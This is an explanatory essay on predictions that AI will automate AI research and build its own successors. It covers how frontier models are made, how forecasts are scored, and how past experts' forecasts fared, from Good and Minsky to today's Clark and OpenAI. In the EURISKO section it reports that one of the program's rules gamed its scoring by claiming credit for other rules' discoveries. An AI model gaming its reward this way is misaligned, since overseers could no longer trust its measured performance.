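# Predictions that AI will build its own successors, and how far expert forecasts of AI can be trusted

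## What exactly is being predicted, and how is a forecast judged?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system builds a more capable AI system, which then builds the next one. Computer scientists have written about the possibility since the 1950s, and it is now also a business plan. The leading AI companies aim to automate AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. AI research here means all the work of making AI systems: ideas, code, experiments, data, training and testing. Some of the people who do that work have given dates and probabilities for when AI will do all of it.

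These forecasts are hard to compare because "AI that builds AI" can mean anything from a program that drafts code for an engineer to a laboratory with no human staff. Knowing how companies make AI systems today makes the differences easier to see.

### From an idea to a finished model

Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and other data and can then write, code and operate a computer. People in the field call the most capable current models "frontier" models. Building one takes roughly six steps.

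1. Someone has an idea: a different mix of training data, say, or a change of design that might let the model learn more from the same compute (the hardware and processing power that train and run AI).
2. Engineers turn the idea into code.
3. Researchers run experiments. They train small models with and without the change and compare them, since a full-sized trial would cost too much. Then they estimate whether the gain will survive at full size, which it does not always do.
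4. The company starts a large training run. Thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts its training data well. Such a run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.
5. Further training makes the model useful. People show it good answers, and it practises on problems in mathematics or programming where a computer can check the result. Training then strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.
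6. Staff test the finished model for ability and for danger, and the company decides who may use it. Its own researchers often get it before the public does, as CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, heard from experts at a workshop in July 2025.

In practice, people go back to an earlier step after a bad test result. Throughout, someone also has to decide which ideas should get scarce compute and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

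An AI system that builds its successor would do all six steps, make those decisions too, and produce a system more capable than itself. It would not have to make chips or build data centres. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because an improved model can be used for further research almost at once, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction.

### Five claims that sound alike

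Forecasters and journalists often conflate the following five claims. An observer with access to a company could, at least in principle, test each one.

| Claim | Observable test |
|---|---|
| AI writes most of the code | AI produces more than half of the new code that the company accepts into its systems |
| AI completes research tasks that take people days | AI succeeds at a stated rate on tasks that skilled people have also done, with their working time on record |
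| AI runs whole research projects | People supply a goal and a budget and then stay out; outside experts judge the result |
| AI trains a better successor with no human labour | Nobody works on the new system between the idea and the final test, and it beats its builder, at AI research among other things |
| Progress accelerates into an intelligence explosion | Advances that would have taken years at the earlier pace arrive within months or less |

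AI already writes most of the code at several companies. By Anthropic's own count, AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much work people still do. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement, reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of pull requests (packages of proposed changes) there involve little human interaction.

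Chan and colleagues estimate that the best AI systems can do research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. Performance is uneven, however. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can finish.

Examples of AI carrying out whole research projects are rarer. One automated pipeline produced research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an Anthropic experiment in which humans set AI agents the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents came close to solving it in a combined 800 hours of running time, while two human researchers made modest progress in about a week.

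Nobody has publicly shown an AI system that trains a better successor unaided. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, October 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A personal blog, The Random Archivist's *2027*, describes the closest experiment, RSI Arena. Ten AI agents each received a base language model and an experimental budget, and all ten turned the model into a working assistant. The best closed a median 76% of the gap to a reference model. But the experiment covered only the further-training step, and it measured the results against an existing model, whereas a successor would have to beat the agent that trained it.

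### Why most of the code is not most of the way

AI can write all of a company's code without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model takes twelve months: four for writing code, five for choosing, running and interpreting experiments, and three for the large training run. If AI then writes all the code instantly, the cycle falls to eight months and progress runs 1.5 times as fast as before. Progress then stays at that speed, because the remaining eight months contain no coding to remove.

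Automating the other steps would shorten the cycle further. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could still slow down, even in a laboratory with no human researchers.

Measures of how much AI speeds up research can differ widely. Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that, if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

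The pace of the company's progress is another quantity, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main finding that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if those ratings are accurate, the company's progress was only about twice as fast as before.

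The twofold figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. A steady doubling of pace would mean two years' worth of progress every year, indefinitely, which would still not be an explosion. By comparison, Chan and colleagues consider a scenario in which the pace rises tenfold, so that a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

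People can disagree about whether a threshold has been met even when it is numerical. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of AI. In its stock-market filing of November 2026, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the METR assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed it already. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) There is no agreed threshold for an intelligence explosion, and Chan and colleagues leave a precise test to future work.

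### AGI and the terms that surveys use

Many forecasts that people cite in this debate give a date for AGI, artificial general intelligence, rather than for AI that builds its own successors. AGI loosely means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, but there is no standard definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, another RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), collects eight definitions that forecasters and companies use for AGI or something close to it. OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work". A group of academics scores models against ten areas of human cognition, and puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way to AGI. One of the eight definitions is the automation of AI research.

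Surveys of AI researchers use two terms. High-level machine intelligence arrives when machines, unaided, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In a 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years, even though the two definitions sound nearly equivalent. The claim that "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" leaves out the second forecast.

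The same term can also change meaning. In an older survey, "high-level machine intelligence" meant machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower bar than doing every task. Sarma and colleagues use the term in both senses in different parts of their report, so readers have to check the wording each time.

Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. A capability can exist inside one company well before ordinary businesses use it, and businesses can use it for years before it shows up in wages or productivity. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

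### Scoring a forecast

A forecast needs a specific event, a deadline and a probability before anyone can check it. "AI will soon improve itself" lacks all three. A forecast that includes them is "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will have trained a better successor with no human labour."

Forecasters often give a date instead of a probability. One person's median forecast is the date by which she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, and a group's median is the middle one of its members' forecasts. People easily mistake a median for a prediction that the event will happen in that year. Someone whose median is 2035 may well think there is a 20% chance of the event happening by 2029, so her forecast allows for it happening that early.

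A forecasting question is resolved when its answer is known, and forecasting websites such as Metaculus write the rules for deciding that answer in advance. Criteria that a stranger can verify are narrower than what people usually mean by AGI, and therefore easier to meet. The Metaculus median for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, and Sarma and colleagues warn that its criteria are less demanding than many common definitions, which probably makes such dates earlier than those from surveys.

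Once enough questions have resolved, we can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happened. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance should have occurred. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

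The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

On the question about the end of 2028, one forecaster might say 60%, roughly the probability that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave in May 2026, while a sceptic might say 10%.

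| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 |
| 10% | (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 | (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01 |

The forecaster who said 60% will get a much better score than the sceptic if the successor arrives in time, and a much worse one if it does not. Neither result would establish who is the better forecaster, because both said that either outcome was possible. If the true chance is 60%, the forecaster who said 60% is exactly right but still has a 40% chance of getting the worse score.

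If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average Brier score over many such questions is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term is due to chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for misjudging the probability. With a true chance of 60%, a forecaster who says 60% averages 0.24, and the sceptic who says 10% averages 0.49. That difference takes repetition to show, but over twenty independent questions of this kind, the forecaster who says 60% each time would finish ahead of the sceptic about 98% of the time.

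A single outcome still carries some information. A successor arriving by the end of 2028 is six times as probable under the 60% forecast as under the sceptic's 10%. No successor arriving by then is 2.25 times as probable under the sceptic's forecast as under the other. Either outcome is a reason to shift some trust towards the forecaster who gave it the higher probability, though the second is weaker evidence.

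Independence is also hard to achieve. Twenty questions about whether AI will pass twenty different tests by December all depend on the same chips, methods and investment. A forecaster who is right about one is likely to be right about most of them, so the set provides much less evidence of skill than twenty independent questions would. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record on AGI because the question has never resolved. The only records available come from smaller, nearer-term questions, and skill at those may not carry over to AGI.

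## What did earlier scientists predict, and were they right?

Scientists have been giving dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Because AGI does not exist yet, the AGI forecasts whose dates have passed were wrong, and the rest cannot be judged yet. Some scientists predicted machines that design better machines, some a machine with all the abilities of a person, and some a single feat such as winning the world chess championship.

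Most of the predicted dates that have already passed were too early. How much these errors should lower our trust in today's forecasts depends partly on what the earlier forecasters wrote, which popular accounts often misquote, and partly on what their more cautious colleagues thought.

### Machines that design machines

AI researchers have wanted to build machines that improve themselves since the field began. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and "improve themselves". They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these in two months. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judge in *The errors, insights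 and lessons of famous AI predictions* that the organisers greatly underestimated how hard all of these tasks would be.

A few years earlier, the mathematician Alan Turing had gone further. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he expected thinking machines to sharpen their wits by talking to one another, outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and eventually take control. He gave no date and did not describe machines building their successors, so this forecast cannot be scored. In 1950 he had predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool 30% of questioners into taking it for a person after five minutes. Programs did not do this reliably until the language models of the 2020s, about a quarter of a century later than he predicted.

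The argument people still quote comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966) reasons roughly as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
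3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Part of Good's argument follows from his definition. Anyone who accepts that such a machine could exist, and that design is an intellectual activity, has to accept that it would be a better designer than any human. (Making a machine also takes experiments and factories, which Good's argument leaves out.) The step from there to an explosion is less secure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on the design step repeating, which Good left implicit. A machine that is better than every human designer may still be unable to design one much better than itself. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before, the gains would be 1,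 ½, ¼ and so on, and their total would never exceed 2. Good said only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but economists and philosophers have since built models of this step.

He was more willing than most to give dates. Muehlhauser (2016) collected four of them in a review of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
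| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", which could then design a better one | About 1979; his margin of error gives 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine as able as "the baby Newton and better", then an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

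All four predictions have failed. Good's central date also slipped by fifteen years between 1959 and 1970, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1959. He did not claim to have calculated these dates. He offered the 1978 date "for what it is worth", and estimated a cost of about $500 million that he said might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

None of the four steps in his argument contains a year, so the missed dates do not refute any of them. Small parts of what he described have since happened. Ord lists AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks in 2016 and a faster way to multiply matrices, the basic operation of modern AI, in 2022. But Chan and colleagues judge that automation has not raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

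Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, modeled a similar idea mathematically in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). In his model, machines speed up the improvement of computer hardware, which in turn speeds up the machines. In a simplified version, suppose that engineers double computing power every two years, and that machines then take over the engineering. The machines' first doubling also takes two years, but they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, then three months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models expects computing power to become infinite. They expect the equations to stop fitting reality before that point.

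Solomonoff estimated when several milestones leading to a runaway phase would arrive, but he gave no separate date for the phase itself, which would begin when machines could match the whole community of computer scientists. No machine has done that yet. Hardware kept improving for decades, mainly through human engineering with help from design software.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did give a range of dates. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he presented at a NASA symposium in 1993, he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened "before 2005 or after 2030". By 2023 there was no system that most people would recognise as superhuman intelligence, but his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. Vinge also defined the event more broadly than Good did, to include networks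 that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. Anyone judging his forecast in 2030 will have to decide whether any of those count.

### EURISKO

While others wrote about self-improving machines, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to build one. His program EURISKO used heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if a design is good, try an extreme version of it". It stored these rules in the same form as the things they applied to, so a rule for improving spaceships could also apply to other rules, or to itself. This let EURISKO invent new heuristics, try them, and keep the ones that seemed to help.

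EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat fed the rules to the program, which simulated many battles and came up with an unusual fleet of many slow, heavily armed ships. He won the American tournament with the program's help in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982. Lenat went through the program's results each morning and discarded bad ideas. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and EURISKO 40%.

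EURISKO changed its own rules, but the changes did not build on each other. After many early discoveries it ran short of interesting ones, and Lenat had to supply new concepts by hand. It also produced rules that exploited its scoring. EURISKO gave a higher value to rules that had contributed to good discoveries, and one rule got the highest value by adding its own name to the list of contributors to discoveries that other rules had made.

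Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later concluded that much of the earlier success had come from how Lenat had written the concepts down. A small random change is much more likely to produce something meaningful in a well-chosen notation than in a poor one. EURISKO could rearrange what Lenat had given it but could not learn much about the outside world. Lenat decided that it lacked common-sense knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge by hand, which he worked on for the rest of his career. EURISKO is only one case, and it ran on a tiny computer by modern standards, but it shows that a program can improve itself for a while and then stop improving.

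### Human-level machines and particular feats

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had better grounds for optimism than most people in the 1950s, because they had written a program that proved theorems in logic. In a talk that Simon gave in 1957 and the two men published in 1958, they predicted that within ten years a computer would "be the world's chess champion" and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also predicted that by then computers would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value", and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

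By 1967 none of these predictions had clearly come true. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, forty years after the talk rather than the predicted ten. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years, which could reasonably count as the predicted theorem. Critics disagree about whether and when a computer wrote good enough music. Most theories in psychology did not take the form of computer programs.

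Simon's most famous prediction is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book of his, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. In the next sentence, Simon said he expected people to keep their economic advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving, and in services where customers deal with a person face to face. So it isn't clear that he was predicting machines as generally capable as people. Read without that qualification, the prediction looks like a forecast of AGI by 1980 or 1985, which failed badly.

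The predictions of Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, are harder to excuse. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. They had not done so when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation later, in the 1990s, no machine could hold an ordinary conversation or reliably recognise a cat in a photograph.

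The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw the article, and wrote a long rebuttal. The article, by Brad Darrach, had errors elsewhere. It misspelt the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot hurrying between offices when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

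Minsky later said he had shared John McCarthy's view that, with hard work, an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years to build. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing this view before 1981, so what he believed in 1970 remains uncertain. The *Life* quotation is very unreliable evidence of a failed expert forecast.

The Dartmouth organisers were far too optimistic, but Armstrong and colleagues argue that, on the evidence of the time, they would have seemed the most reliable forecasters available. They had built computers and programs, had a record of reducing hard problems to simple models, and had broken their plan into sensible parts. Computers could already do complicated arithmetic, which people associated with high intelligence, so understanding a sentence, which any child can do, did not look especially difficult. Many things people find easy turned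 out to be very hard to program. The hardware did give some reason for doubt at the time. The IBM 701, which Rochester had helped to design, had about nine kilobytes of memory, and expecting intelligence from a machine like that meant assuming that most of the human brain is unnecessary.

### Dreyfus, Shannon and the radiologists

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared AI researchers to alchemists in his 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the researchers ignored the report or misdescribed it. His main observation was that AI kept repeating a cycle of early success on a simple problem, grand claims, unexpected difficulty, and disappointment. He correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would also end in disappointment. He explained that this happened because people use context to resolve ambiguous sentences and recognise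 objects without following conscious rules, so programmers could not simply write the rules down.

Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak but was impressed by it. He thinks Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and largely for the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues agree, but point out where he overreached. Dreyfus suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that nothing could be done at the time to work directly towards intelligent machines. He thought people would eventually have to consider machines that were not digital. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, an MIT program. Digital computers have since beaten the best human chess players, and they can translate most texts well enough to follow.

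His defenders can say that by "digital computer" he often meant one that follows hand-written symbolic rules, and Muehlhauser reads him this way. On that narrower reading his argument has held up well, because today's systems learn from data instead. But it then applies to only one method, and gives no reason to expect that nobody would find another.

Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, had said something similar in 1961 with less certainty. He thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component has an easily described job. That description fits modern neural networks fairly well, although engineers run them on digital chips. Shannon did not say when people would build such a computer, but he suggested that they might find it very difficult to design.

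Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks and co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, made the opposite mistake to Dreyfus. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because neural networks would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals kept training radiologists. In 2025 American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered about 1,200 places, a record, and radiologists earned around $520,000 a year on average, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the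 timing but not the direction.

Hinton was partly right about the technology. American regulators have approved hundreds of AI products for radiology, and some match specialists on particular tasks. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and take legal responsibility for the result. Hinton knew a great deal about how fast image recognition was improving, but his advice to stop training radiologists also depended on how hospitals work, and he wasn't an expert on that.

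### What happens when one counts the predictions

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the ones that were badly wrong. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) therefore used a larger collection. Two researchers for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, including 95 about when human-level AI would arrive.

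Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone had given a range, he took the middle, and if they had given a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. Vaguer statements required judgement, since "within thirty years" could be a range or a deadline. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, later noticed that this method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. Armstrong mentions in *AI timeline prediction data* that one of the entries is his own guess from 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert prediction and no longer stood by it.

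The predicted dates varied widely. Excluding dates after 2100, Armstrong and colleagues calculated a standard deviation of 26 years, and they found no sign that the predictions converged over time. There was some clustering, though. Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 predictions "expert" and 33 "non-expert", and 21 of the first group and 13 of the second put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

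A cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to attract attention and funding, but far enough away that the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check. The data cannot rule this out, but an honest forecaster could also keep giving the same answer. Suppose she thinks the necessary breakthrough has a 3% chance of happening each year. Her median forecast is then about 23 years away, and if the breakthrough hasn't happened a decade later, it is still about 23 years away. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed. She should not give the same answer forever, though. If the chance had been 3% a year since 1960, there would have been only about a 13% chance of reaching 2026 without the breakthrough, which suggests that the true chance was lower, at least in the early decades.

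Two analyses found little support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the author's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI's arrival within five years of the author's expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expected AI to take.

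The study is best known for the claim that experts' predictions were no better than other people's, or at least indistinguishable from them. That finding rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data had no column saying who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the possible answers. An AI researcher who gave an argument for his date therefore counted as a non-expert, while an amateur who deferred to experts could count as an expert. Five people, including Good, were counted as both. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but their 2014 paper with ÓhÉigeartaigh had already repeated the claim.

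Armstrong then counted again, grouping the forecasters by their actual line of work. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results.

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

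The groups differ, although each is small. People who work on AGI expect it soonest. They may know more about it, but someone who thinks AGI is a century away is also unlikely to choose it as a career, so the optimism of people in the field is weak evidence that they are right. We also can't tell from the table which group was most accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived when the researchers did the count.

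AI Impacts also cleaned the data, removing duplicates and some entries that were not about general AI, which left 65 predictions. In this version, described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median predicted date among forecasts since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteered a prediction in public tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered a survey, as one would expect if people with exciting views are more likely to publish them.

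Armstrong and Sotala also suspected that recent forecasters were making the same errors as earlier ones, because fifteen of the predictions they had collected had already failed and these looked much like the rest. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. If in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person had predicted AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty, six of the nine predictions would have failed by the end of 2010. Three of those six would be ten-year predictions, compared with three of all nine. Because short predictions expire first, failed predictions should include a larger share of short ones than the whole collection does. If they don't, something else about the predictions must have changed.

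Comparing old and new predictions directly is a better test. Forecasters before and after 2000 predicted similar waits, which suggests that they had not learned much from the intervening decades and is a mild reason to doubt the newer predictions. However, all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

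Forecasters can also be tested on many small predictions instead of one large one. In a 1999 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made dozens of claims about 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess as 172 separate statements. The volunteers rated 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, even with the deadline extended to 2011. Armstrong and colleagues consider this impressive, given how specific many of the claims were. Kurzweil's own review found 102 out of 108 correct, so it is probably wise to discount forecasters' accounts of their own successes.

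### Was everyone too optimistic?

Six early predictions are a small sample, and they came only from people who chose to make them. Most early papers on AI contained no prediction of when machines would reach human level. Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason than enthusiasts to write about it, so the published forecasts may misrepresent what the field believed.

Some early predictions were cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued that people and computers would first work as partners, with people setting the goals. He reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military value before 1980. That would leave about fifteen years for the partnership, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

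The best evidence is a survey from 1972, fifteen years after Simon's talk, in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists working in or near the field when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within twenty years, 32% said between twenty and fifty, and 42% said more than fifty, so the typical researcher did not expect human-level AI any time soon. The first group was clearly wrong. The second group's time had run out by 2022, and on most definitions they were wrong too. The largest group has not been wrong so far. AI Impacts compared the survey with ten run after 2005 and found that its median of fifty years was the third longest of the eleven, though that figure is rough because Michie offered few answers to choose from.

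There are no surveys of AI researchers from the 1950s and 1960s, so we can't rule out that the field was too optimistic then. Muehlhauser thinks that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that some leading researchers did expect it within a couple of decades. John McCarthy reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in ten years. After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as something they might see soon.

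Hardly anyone was promising human-level AI during the boom of the early 1980s, though people often cite the boom as a second failure of that prediction. The collection that Armstrong and Sotala used contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all based on extending trends in computing power. Companies in the 1980s were buying expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and then shrank. AI researchers had already coined the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, because they remembered the 1960s and feared another collapse.

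So the claim that experts have been promising human-level AI in twenty years ever since the 1950s is an exaggeration. Muehlhauser also found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in the cleaned data came from three sources: a handful of the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the forecasts moved in the same social circles as many of the futurists. He therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the data, including the clustering around twenty years.

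### Missed dates and future arrivals

Scientists who predicted when human-level AI would arrive did so poorly. They disagreed by decades, those who published early were too optimistic, and the few whose scepticism looks good in hindsight sometimes took it too far. Armstrong and Sotala think this was predictable, because experts do well at tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, such as weather forecasting, while someone who predicts AGI may wait a career to learn whether she was right.

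These failed predictions do not show that human-level AI will never arrive. Until it exists, every prediction of it whose date has passed must be wrong, and any correct ones have dates still in the future. In 1996, everyone who had set an earlier date for a computer chess champion had been wrong, and Simon and Newell's deadline had passed almost thirty years before, but Deep Blue beat the world champion the following year.

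The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that past errors are no good reason to think AI is impossible, and that assuming it will take thousands of years is at least as unjustified as assuming the opposite. But the errors are a reason to make forecasts less precise. Good's predicted date of 1978 and Dreyfus's claim that AI was near its limit were wrong in opposite directions, and both men should have allowed for more uncertainty.

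## Who now predicts that AI will build its own successors, and on what evidence?

Good and Minsky made their predictions decades before a machine could write a useful program from a description in English. The people who now predict that AI will build its own successors work with such machines every day and can point to measurements. Most of them work for the companies trying to build AI that can do this, and much of the evidence comes from those companies.

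### Probabilities, goals and possibilities

Jack Clark of Anthropic has given one of the few forecasts with both a date and a probability. In *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, he put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. If 2027 ends without such a system, his estimates imply a chance of about 43% that one appears in 2028 (30 of the remaining 70 percentage points).

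Clark describes the event in two ways. Early in the essay it is an AI system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and near the end it is a frontier model able to train one. Under either description, the forecast could come true without any company letting a system build its successor, and the successor need not be better than its builder. So people could still disagree in January 2029 about whether he was right. Clark also expects an easier version, perhaps within a year or two, in which a smaller, cheaper model trains its successor from start to finish. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him that same week calling the 2028 event "more likely than not", a slightly weaker claim than 60% or more.

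OpenAI has published goals but not the probability of meeting them. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set September 2026 as the target for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes the 2028 system as one that "can work under human supervision", so OpenAI could reach its goal on time without Clark's forecast coming true. A company can also set a goal that it will probably miss, though OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards March 2028.

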